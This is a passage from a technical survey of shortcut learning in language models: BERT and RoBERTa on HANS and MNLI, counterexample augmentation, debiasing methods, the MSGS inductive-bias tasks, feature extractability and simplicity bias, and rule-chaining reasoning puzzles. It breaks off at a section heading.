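Accuracy on non-entailed passives rose only from 1% to 13%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pre-training may not have given it a strong representation of passives, as the representational inadequacy hypothesis would predict. BERT may instead have learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the hypothesis puts the premise's words in a different order. This rule fits every swapped pair in the added data and gives the right answer for HANS's misleading prepositions, relative clauses and conjunctions. It fails on the premise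 "The senators were helped by the managers" and the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers", where the shared words keep their order. It also gives the wrong answer for entailed passives, on which BERT's accuracy fell from 100% to 67%. Averaged over both kinds of passive, BERT scored 40%, worse than guessing.

BERT can't have followed this rule consistently, because the rule would have got every entailed passive wrong and BERT got two thirds of them right. The rule also doesn't explain why accuracy rose from 2% to 50% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the word order stays the same.

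Another training set tests the rule more directly by mixing swapped sentences with passives. Some of the passives change the word order but keep the meaning, and others keep the word order but change the meaning. A model that went by word order alone would get these passives wrong in training. With 405 pairs of this kind, BERT got 64% of the overlap non-entailments and 92% of the entailments right, compared with 71% and 77% for swapped sentences alone. So BERT kept most of the improvement when the data contradicted the rule, and it lost much less accuracy on the entailments.

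### Editing examples to change their labels

People can also write the counterexamples by hand. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had annotators edit existing examples just enough to change the correct label. For example, if the premise describes a man riding a bicycle and the hypothesis says that he is sleeping, an annotator could turn the contradiction into an entailment by rewriting the premise so that he is dozing on a bench. "Sleeping" now appears with both labels, so a model needs the premise to tell the two pairs apart.

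This approach doesn't require researchers to list the shortcuts in advance, but its success depends on which edits people think of. If editors produce contradictions mostly by adding "not" to the hypothesis, they reinforce the association between negation and contradiction that MNLI already contains.

Training on edited examples can also make a model worse at the original task. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports this effect in a RoBERTa model that judges whether a table supports a sentence. Further training on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples improved the model's accuracy on other counterfactual examples but lowered it on the original tests. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, this suggests a conflict between the two kinds of data rather than a simple gap in the original data.

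### The counterexamples already in MNLI

All these methods add counterexamples, but MNLI already has some. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) examined how much models learn from them. They fine-tuned five models on MNLI, five times each, for 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four. They did the same with the Quora question pairs from GLUE and tested the resulting models on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table gives average accuracy in percent.

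| | MNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT (smaller version) | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT (larger version) | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa (smaller version) | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa (larger version) | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

BERT without pre-training does no better on HANS than a model that answers "entailment" to everything. The larger RoBERTa scores 77.1%, so if it gets nearly all the entailments right, it also gets a little over half of the non-entailments right. Neither result involved adding examples to MNLI or specifying which heuristic the models should avoid.

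Part of the gain came from longer training. The smaller BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues traced this late improvement to the non-entailments in MNLI with high word overlap. The model took more than 15 passes to fit these completely, much longer than for the average example. Researchers normally stop training when the MNLI score levels off, which is before the model has learned all it can from these rare examples.

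Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailments in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, about 0.2% of the training set. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words more strictly.) To find out whether such pairs explain the HANS scores, Tu and colleagues ranked all the non-entailments by word overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest overlap. When they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

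The cut removed far more than the 727 pairs with complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap must matter too. It took away examples that could teach the models about grammar, and it also made word overlap a more reliable sign of entailment in the remaining data. The experiment shows that the models depended on the removed pairs, but it can't separate these two effects.

A second experiment removed far fewer examples. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on the Quora pairs together with several other datasets, which raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing the 228 Quora pairs that use the same words but are not paraphrases lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. So most of the benefit of the other datasets depended on fewer than one in a thousand of the Quora pairs. Almost none of the benefit came from the HANS pairs in the extra data,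 although they were the most obvious source of help.

Without the extra datasets, pre-training did not reliably help on PAWS. Tu and colleagues think the Quora data has too few counterexamples for sentences as complex as those in PAWS, which average 21 words, compared with nine in HANS. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. This suggests that success on HANS is weak evidence of how a model handles longer sentences with rearranged words.

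Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models generalise from rare examples but "do not extrapolate to unseen patterns". That may be slightly too strong, because BERT handled prepositions and adverbs well when McCoy and colleagues left the templates for them out of the training data. But those patterns were not entirely new to BERT, since MNLI contains ordinary sentences with prepositions and adverbs.

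### Learning the heuristic from 1,536 examples

If counterexamples teach a model to avoid the overlap heuristic, training with almost none of them should encourage it. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, found that it does, even in a model that starts out largely free of the heuristic. Instead of adding a new layer to the larger RoBERTa, they wrote each pair as a text with a blank between the premise and the hypothesis, and compared the probabilities that RoBERTa gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the missing word. RoBERTa can do this before any fine-tuning because it learned to fill in blanks in pre-training.

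Before fine-tuning, the model scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. The HANS score is modest, but a general preference for one answer can't explain it, since that would give 50%. After fine-tuning on 512 examples of each label, the MNLI score rose to 84.3% and the HANS score fell to 54.8%. On the overlap templates, accuracy reached 100% for the entailments and fell below 10% for the non-entailments.

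This seems to contradict Tu and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same pre-trained model on all of MNLI and got 77.1% on HANS. The number of counterexamples could explain the difference. If 727 of MNLI's pairs are counterexamples, a sample of 1,536 pairs would contain about three. RoBERTa would then learn early that overlap goes with entailment, but would need much more data to learn the exceptions.

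Utama and colleagues regard the loss as a kind of forgetting. To reduce it, they added a penalty for moving the network's weights away from their pre-trained values:

L = α L_FT + (1 − α) (λ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_FT is the ordinary training loss, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after pre-training, and α and λ set the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, RoBERTa scored 60.2% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI, keeping most of its original HANS score and losing less than two points on MNLI. A model therefore doesn't need the heuristic to do well on MNLI.

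### Training against a known shortcut

Researchers can also leave the examples alone and change how much each one affects the model. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model that can use only the suspected shortcut, such as word overlap. They then train the main model in combination with it. The simplest version is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to one:

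p̂ = softmax( log p + log b )

Here p stands for the main model's probabilities, b for the shortcut model's, and p̂ for the combined ones. Training adjusts only the main model, and the researchers discard the shortcut model before testing.

Suppose a pair has complete overlap and the shortcut model gives 0.8 to entailment, 0.1 to neutral and 0.1 to contradiction. Before training, the main model gives each label 1/3, so the combined probabilities are also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Training raises the correct label's score in proportion to one minus its combined probability. This difference is only 0.2 if the correct label is entailment, because the shortcut model already gives entailment a high probability, and 0.9 if the correct label is neutral. In ordinary training, it would be 0.67 in both cases.

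Now suppose the main model has learned to give neutral 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. Multiplying by the shortcut model's probabilities gives 0.04 for entailment, 0.09 for neutral and 0.005 for contradiction. After rescaling, neutral gets only 0.67, so the counterexample still has considerable influence on training even though the main model is already right. The method works as if the data had more counterexamples, but the data must already contain at least a few.

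The mathematical justification assumes that, once we know the label, the shortcut features carry no information about the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this is false. They added a marker to each MNLI hypothesis that usually matched the label, and a second marker that indicated whether the first was reliable. When the first marker was unreliable, the main model (an older type of network) assigned a probability of 22.5% to the label that marker indicated. A model that ignored the marker would have assigned about 33%. The main model had learned to avoid the label the marker indicated, which is also a shortcut. A version of the method in which the main model learns how much weight to give the shortcut model raised the figure to 34.5%.

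Min and colleagues collected HANS results for several such methods, all using BERT. A product of experts by Rabeeh Karimi Mahabadi and James Henderson got 62% of the overlap non-entailments and 94% of the entailments right. It did worse on non-entailments for the narrower heuristics, with 19% for unbroken runs of words and 30% for grammatical units. The adjustable version from Clark and colleagues, with an added penalty to stop the model ignoring the shortcut, scored 77%, 45% and 60% on the non-entailments, in the same order, but only 68% on the overlap entailments. Clark and colleagues tuned that penalty on the test set, so its scores are probably somewhat too high.

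### Finding the shortcuts automatically

These methods require someone to name the shortcut first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to look for candidate shortcuts. The model receives MNLI pairs without their labels and writes short programs that each check for a surface pattern, such as a negative word in the hypothesis. From 625 candidates, statistical tests selected ten that predict a label.

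Ravuru and Srivastava test which of the ten patterns a trained classifier relies on. They have GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the result. They count a pattern as used if removing it reliably lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label. Nine of the ten patterns met this criterion for BERT and six did for RoBERTa. The strongest correlation in the data, between contradiction and a premise with "always" or "every" followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "no", did not meet it for either model.

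Word overlap had the largest effect. When the rewriting left a pair of sentences with no more than two words in common, the probability of entailment fell by about 15 points. This may overstate how much the models use a shortcut, because rewording a sentence can make an inference harder to recognise, and a careful reader might also become less sure. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't keep everything else about a sentence fixed. When they checked 100 of the rewritten pairs, 94 still had the correct label.

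They then used the confirmed patterns to train new classifiers. The best method for BERT was a product of experts that also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. It averaged 65.0% on HANS over three runs, 12.6 points above ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. RoBERTa already scored 74.5% with ordinary training and gained 4.1 points. With only three runs and this much variation, it is unclear which of the closely ranked methods is best for BERT.

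The 12.6-point gain also depends on the baseline. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT scored about 52.4% on HANS after ordinary training, but Tu and colleagues reached 62.5% with the same version of BERT by fine-tuning it for longer. More passes through the original data may therefore provide most of the apparent benefit of removing shortcuts.

Other methods have improved on a stronger baseline. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) uses a small, weak model to sort the training examples, on the assumption that this model will get the counterexamples wrong. During training, the method blends the main model's internal representation of each ordinary example with that of a counterexample with the same label. This raised the larger RoBERTa's HANS score from 74.7% to 80.1%. On the paper's out-of-distribution test for MNLI, the smaller BERT scored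 62.4% with ordinary training, 69.7% with a product of experts and 75.6% with the blended representations. Like the other debiasing methods, this one makes more use of counterexamples already in the training set.

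## Constructed tasks in which two rules fit the data

MNLI is poorly suited to measuring a model's inductive bias because the competing rules don't fit it equally well. The overlap heuristic fails on a few hundred pairs, and nobody can list all the other rules a model might learn from the same data. Some researchers therefore write their own training sets, in which a rule about grammar and a rule about surface features give the same label to every example. They then test the model on sentences where the two rules disagree. Because both rules fit the training labels equally well, a consistent choice between them must come from the model and the way it learns.

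### Twenty tasks with two solutions

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known set of such tasks, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set). It pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, which gives 20 tasks. Each task is a yes-or-no classification of single sentences, so it is much simpler than NLI.

| Kind | Feature | Yes | No |
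|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Begins with "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Is longer than a set number of words | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Surface | Contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Has "the" before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Surface | Is in title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |
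| Linguistic | Has an irregular past verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Linguistic | Has an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Linguistic | Has a "control" verb or adjective | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Linguistic | Has a main verb ending in "-ing" | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |

(In the "control" example, Sue is the one who is eager as well as the one who may sleep. "Likely" describes the chance that she will sleep, not Sue.)

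One of the tasks pairs the last feature, the form of the main verb, with the presence of "the". Its training set contains sentences like these:

- Yes: "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase."
- No: "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase."

In the first sentence, the main verb is "hating" and the word "the" appears. In the second, the main verb is "hated" and there is no "the". Each sentence has one verb ending in "-ing", so looking for that ending anywhere in the sentence won't work, but a model can get every training example right by looking for "the". The test sentences separate the two rules:

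- Main verb in "-ing", no "the": "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children."
- Main verb not in "-ing", but with "the": "These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children."

A model that learned the grammatical rule answers yes and then no. One that learned to look for "the" answers no and then yes.

The test sentences also have a new structure, with the main verb after the embedded clause instead of before it. This stops a model from succeeding by recognising a template, but a model that had learned to check the first verb would give the same two answers as one that had learned to check for "the". Warstadt and colleagues therefore included a further set of sentences with the new structure in which the intended rules agree, such as "These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children". Both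 intended rules give yes for this sentence, while the first-verb rule gives no.

They summarise the answers on the test sentences in a linguistic bias score (LBS), which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the labels that the linguistic rule gives:

LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

TP and TN count the correct yes and no answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always did the opposite, as the surface rule requires. A score near 0 means it favored neither rule. If a model's answers match the linguistic rule on 400 of 500 yes sentences and 400 of 500 no sentences, its score is (160,000 − 10,000) / 250,000, or 0.6.

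A low score would mean little if the model couldn't detect the linguistic feature. Nine control tasks check this, one for each feature, with training data in which only that feature predicts the label. Warstadt and colleagues excluded from their main comparison any result where the model scored below 0.7 on either control.

### Features learned early and preferred late

To see how the preference develops, they pre-trained twelve versions of RoBERTa from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and online books. They compared these with Facebook's smaller RoBERTa model, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion words.

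Most of the models, including some with very little pre-training, passed most of the controls almost perfectly, but models trained on less than 100 million words did badly on those for adjectives and control constructions. On the ambiguous tasks, all the models trained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only Facebook's RoBERTa followed the linguistic rule with any regularity, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

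Real training data usually contains a few counterexamples, so Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with sentences on which the rules disagree, labelled by the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic rule with between 10 and 30 such sentences, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words with between 30 and 100. Models pretrained on a million words never fully switched. When the choice was between irregular verbs and title case, Facebook's RoBERTa needed 10 sentences to switch, while the versions pretrained on 100 million and a billion words needed 100.

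A model can therefore detect a grammatical feature long before it tends to use it. This helps explain how BERT can encode who did what to whom and still fail on HANS. Whether a model prefers the grammatical feature also depends on the surface feature it competes with. Most of the models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they relied heavily on title case.

The figure of 30 billion words needs some caution because it comes from a single model, Facebook's RoBERTa, which was trained on more text than the others and also on news and web pages. The trend among the models trained on 10 million, 100 million and a billion words is more reliable, since they have the same architecture and similar sources of text.

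A model that prefers linguistic rules on MSGS does not necessarily prefer them on NLI. Warstadt and colleagues note that Facebook's RoBERTa still adopts surface rules when trained on MNLI, and they suggest that NLI needs more pre-training because it combines grammar with word meaning and world knowledge. A task they discarded supports this suggestion. It tested whether models recognize antonyms, which matter for many contradictions, and only Facebook's RoBERTa could pass the control.

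Later results make the amount of text look less decisive. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to pre-train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by adolescence. The evaluation included six of the MSGS tasks without counterexamples. The table gives the average LBS and the scores on the two main-verb tasks, including the one with the men and the vase.

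| | Words in pre-training | Average of six tasks | Main verb or "the" | Main verb or "the" before "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (smaller version) | about 30 billion | −0.37 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
| Llama 2 | trillions | −0.24 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| ELC-BERT | up to 100 million | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Contextualizer | up to 100 million | 0.24 | −0.32 | 0.30 |

ELC-BERT has a modified architecture, and Contextualizer is trained on texts in a special order. Both had a stronger linguistic preference on average than Llama 2, which was trained on more than ten thousand times as much text. But ELC-BERT scored −0.51 and −0.46 on the two tasks about control constructions, so its preference for the main verb did not extend to grammar in general.

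RoBERTa's average of −0.37 looks worse than its results in 2020. The competition used fewer features, but that doesn't clearly explain the difference. According to *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), the organisers kept three linguistic and two surface features. They dropped both sentence length, which RoBERTa had rarely relied on, and title case, which it had tended to rely on. Both sets of results show that a lot of pre-training doesn't guarantee that a model will use the linguistic rule when the data fit both rules.

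### Measuring how easy a feature is to find

The MSGS controls show that a model can learn a feature, but they don't measure how easily, and ease of learning may be the missing part of the explanation. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that a fine-tuned model's choice of rule depends on how easily the right feature can be extracted after pre-training, compared with the shortcut, and on how many counterexamples the training data contains.

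They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the sentences. The sender and receiver train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next ones:

MDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the classifier trained on the examples before the i-th, though in practice it is retrained only after each block of examples. A label takes one bit to encode if the classifier gives it a probability of one half, and about 0.015 bits if the probability is 99%. If the classifier learns the feature after a few examples, nearly all the labels take few bits, so the total is small. The total is large if the classifier needs thousands of examples, even if its final accuracy is just as high.

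Lovering and colleagues use t (target) for the feature that determines the label and s for the shortcut. Relative extractability is MDL(s)/MDL(t), which is above 1 if the target is easier to find. In the training data, the two features mostly occur together or not at all. The counterexamples contain the shortcut without the target, and their share of the training set ranged from 0% to 50%. The target never occurs without the shortcut.

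The first experiments used sequences of ten numbers and a small network of an older type. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 400 bits for 200,000 examples. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which was just as easy, the network stopped making mistakes on counterexamples once they made up 0.1% of the training data. When the target was whether the first number equalled the last, the description length was about 398,000 bits, roughly twice that of guessing, because the classifiers overfitted the early blocks. The network then kept using the shortcut even when a large part of the training data contradicted it.

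For pre-trained models, they generated 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. In one, the target feature is whether a word like "ever" appears in a context that allows it, and the shortcut is the presence of a negative word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features and is grammatical. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is a counterexample to the shortcut, because it contains "not" in a position that doesn't allow "ever".

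Across the datasets, the rank correlation between relative extractability and test performance was 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. The models often used the target without any counterexamples in training when it was easier to find than the shortcut, but they needed a large share of counterexamples when it was much harder to find.

T5 fits the account less well. The target's description length alone predicted T5's performance better (−0.91) than the ratio did, so how easy the shortcut was to extract seems to have mattered little. The 20 datasets also cover only three grammatical phenomena, and Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. Showing that would require making a feature easier to extract and testing whether the model then used it more.

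If Lovering and colleagues are right, the two explanations that Min and colleagues offered for BERT's failures on HANS are ends of a scale. A feature can be present in BERT's representations but much harder to find than word overlap, and the number of counterexamples then determines which of the two BERT uses. That would fit the quick improvement on subject–object swaps and the much smaller one on passives, but this is a guess, since Lovering and colleagues didn't measure description lengths for NLI.

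It also suggests another reading of MSGS, in which more pre-training may have made the linguistic features easier to extract, until they could compete with the surface features. Warstadt and colleagues instead describe their models as learning features first and learning which ones matter later. The controls can't distinguish these explanations, because they measure how well a model performs after training and not how quickly it reaches that performance.

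### The same pattern with rewards

Many later language models go through reinforcement learning, where they produce text and receive a numerical reward instead of a correct label. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the experiment in this setting with GPT-2. In one task, they put a rating out of ten in front of a film review. They rewarded the model for continuing in a positive tone if the rating was above six and in a negative tone otherwise. The shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. In most of the training data, this word appeared only with high ratings.

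Without counterexamples, GPT-2 scored higher on prompts where the features conflicted if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. When the target was harder to extract, the model needed more counterexamples before it stopped using the shortcut: 1% for a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5% for the ratings task and 50% for a task about counting spaces.

A model could learn to reject the shortcut without learning the target. When Cruz and colleagues tested prompts with the target but no shortcut, a combination that never occurred in training, more counterexamples reliably helped in the ratings task but not in most of the others. In the task about spaces, when counterexamples made up half the training data, the model also did badly on prompts with both features. It may have learned to write something negative every time. The experiments are weak evidence about how current models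 behave, because they used only two sizes of GPT-2, one shortcut at a time, and no runs in which training had plainly failed.

### Why simple rules come first

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. This is usually an advantage, because it keeps a network from memorising its training set, but it leads the network to learn a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler than the right rule.

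In the tasks so far, the two rules fit the data equally or almost equally well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found that networks can prefer a simple feature even when it predicts the label less well. They distinguish between predictivity, which is how often a feature matches the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one artificial dataset, the better feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Networks that could compute only linear functions showed little of this bias. An image classifier behaved similarly when the shortcut was the colour of a large circle and the better feature was the colour of a small square.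 None of these experiments involved text.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation for when a network should move from one rule to another. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For a rule p and N training examples, the expected length is

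cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that it costs compared with the true probabilities. The first part is paid once and the second for every example, so a complicated but accurate rule becomes the cheaper one when N exceeds

(L_right − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_right)

Suppose there are two labels, the right rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and never fails, and the shortcut fails on 0.2% of examples. Encoding the labels with the best predictions based on the shortcut then takes about 0.02 extra bits per example, so the right rule gives a shorter total description after roughly 100,000 examples. If the shortcut fails on 2% of examples, it takes about 0.14 extra bits per example, and the right rule needs only about 14,000 examples. More data and more counterexamples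 both favor the right rule, much as they seem to for RoBERTa and the overlap heuristic.

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether the digit was smaller or greater than five, and the digit's colour usually indicated the answer. The researchers estimated how hard each rule was to learn by training networks on data where only one feature was informative, then predicted how much mixed data a network would need before it switched rules. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed amounts had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

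More data did not always lead to a better rule. In another version, small watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but the network had to memorise many of them. The network used the digit when it had a moderate amount of data, but with more data it switched to the watermarks, which would be useless on images from another source.

All these networks started from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training shortens the description length of good rules, so a model can learn them from less labelled data. This agrees with what Lovering and colleagues found. But Marty and colleagues did not test the idea, and researchers would have to measure L(p) separately for every pre-trained model.

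### When a more reliable shortcut helps

On either account, making a shortcut more reliable should make a network more likely to use it. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found the opposite in very small transformers trained on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. For the list 4, 7, 12, 3, 5, the sum (31) is odd but the largest number (12) is even, so the shortcut gives the wrong label.

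They varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut was right, and trained 30 networks for each setting. The table gives the number of networks that at some point in training got every one of 2,048 counterexamples right. (Attention heads are the parallel parts of a transformer layer that pass information between positions.)

| Shortcut right on | 1 layer, 1 head | 1 layer, 2 heads | 2 layers, 1 head | 2 layers, 2 heads |
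|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 16 | 23 |

None of the largest networks learned the sum at 50%, where the shortcut is no better than guessing, but 23 of them did at 90%. Those 23 typically learned the shortcut first, getting nearly all the counterexamples wrong, and learned the right rule hundreds or thousands of passes later.

Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that agree with it produce almost no error and hardly change the weights. The counterexamples still produce large errors, so they come to dominate training. In the largest networks at 90%, the counterexamples' average effect on the weights ended up about 17 times as strong as that of the other examples.

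Strong signals from counterexamples can't be the whole explanation, because a network can receive them and still be stuck on the shortcut. In the one-layer, one-head networks that stayed on the shortcut, the ratio of a counterexample's pull to an ordinary example's was 8.8 when 90% of the examples were ordinary and 2.4 when 70% were. Those are close to 9:1 and 7:3, the ratios at which the strong pull of a few counterexamples just balances the weak pull of many ordinary examples. Chou and Hoang think that a second layer lets the network build the right rule while keeping the shortcut, but they describe their evidence as correlational.

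A second layer did not help on every task. When the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three and the shortcut used the largest number, the best one-layer setting succeeded in 15 of 30 runs and the best two-layer setting in eight. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 largest networks reached a perfect score at 90%, but 15 of those 21 later fell back towards the shortcut.

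In the experiments with pre-trained models, adding counterexamples reduced reliance on the shortcut. Chou and Hoang's results are weak grounds for adding more examples to MNLI that favour the overlap heuristic. Their networks had to learn addition from scratch, over 15,000 passes through the data, and learning the shortcut may have helped them start. BERT has already learned a good deal of grammar before fine-tuning, which takes about three passes.

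Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, also trained small transformers from scratch, on a harder puzzle of the same kind. The input is a string of d ones and zeros, and the label is whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd number of ones. A larger d makes the rule harder to find, and flipping some labels makes it less predictive, so Paren could adjust difficulty and predictiveness separately.

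With 18 positions and 10,000 training steps, the transformer reached 75.7% on new strings after training on 8,000 examples, but only 50.1% after training on 80,000. Its accuracy on the larger training set was also about 50%, so it had learned nothing yet, rather than learning a worse rule. With ten times as many steps, it got everything right. Marty and colleagues' formula gives the optimal rule for a dataset, but training may end before a network finds that rule.

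Paren also compared the transformers with simpler networks that have no attention heads. The transformers handled flipped labels better and long strings worse. One test had five easy features that were each right 60% of the time and one hard feature that was always right. With only 8,000 examples, both kinds of network usually failed to use the hard feature once it had ten or more positions. With unlimited fresh examples, the simpler networks did better, but the transformers often did worse. The comparison is uneven because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

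A pre-trained model does not have to search through hidden positions to find the subject of a sentence, so Paren's numbers are a poor guide to how much training BERT needs. But fine-tuning can also be stopped too early, as Tu and colleagues found when they trained BERT on MNLI for longer than usual.

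## Teaching models formal deduction from examples

Some researchers avoid disputes about labels by training models on logic puzzles written in English. Schlegel and colleagues point out that NLI datasets often treat "Alice is holding a dog" as contradicting "Alice is holding a cat", although she could be holding both. A program works out whether the conclusion of a logic puzzle follows, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The program can also generate as many puzzles as training requires and record how many steps each one takes.

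The labels are beyond dispute only because the puzzles have fixed conventions, which don't always match ordinary reasoning. In many puzzles, a statement is false unless the facts and rules prove it. If the only information is that a car without petrol doesn't work, the correct answer is that the car isn't working, because nothing proves that it has petrol.

### Chaining rules written in English

The best-known positive result comes from *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, in which Peter Clark and two colleagues trained RoBERTa models they called RuleTakers. In one puzzle, the model is given the fact that Bob is big and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", and must decide whether Bob is green. The proof uses one rule and then the other, so the question has depth 2, while a question that only repeats a stated fact has depth 0. Each puzzle has up to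 16 facts and nine rules, most of them irrelevant to any one question.

The team trained five models on puzzles with different maximum depths and tested them all on questions up to depth 5. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Depth of question | Trained on depth 0 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
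| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The model trained on depth-0 questions learned to answer "false" to any fact that the puzzle didn't state. This was always right in its training data but usually wrong on deep questions, most of which ask about provable facts. The model trained on questions up to depth 3, however, was almost perfect on questions that needed two more steps than any it had seen. What it learned extends to longer proofs, at least in puzzles from the same generator.

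To test whether the answers depended on the proofs, the team deleted one sentence of the puzzle at a time for conclusions that were true. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its answer more than 99% of the time. When the proof needed the sentence, the conclusion no longer followed and the answer should have changed to "false", which it did in 81% of cases.

The models also did well on puzzles from other sources. On a classic problem about which birds can fly, with exceptions for ostriches and wounded birds, every model trained on at least one step of reasoning got at least 39 of the 40 questions right. The results on four sets of rules about electrical circuits are harder to interpret. On the largest set, the model trained on up to five steps of reasoning scored 76.7%, while the one that could only look up stated facts scored 91.9%, so a high score on that set evidently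 doesn't require chaining rules. The team traced most of the errors by models trained on deeper reasoning to a kind of question that was very rare in their training data.

Natural wording was a bigger obstacle. Crowdworkers rewrote facts and rules in their own words, so that one young, rough and blue character became "on the young side, but rough" and "often feels rather blue". The best existing model scored 66.6% on these puzzles, while a model trained partly on other paraphrases scored 98.8%. Pre-training also helped, since accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3% when the team replaced every word with another random word, consistently but without regard to grammar. They leave open whether this counts as reasoning and claim only that the models reliably reproduce a formal reasoner's answers.

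### Supplying a missing premise

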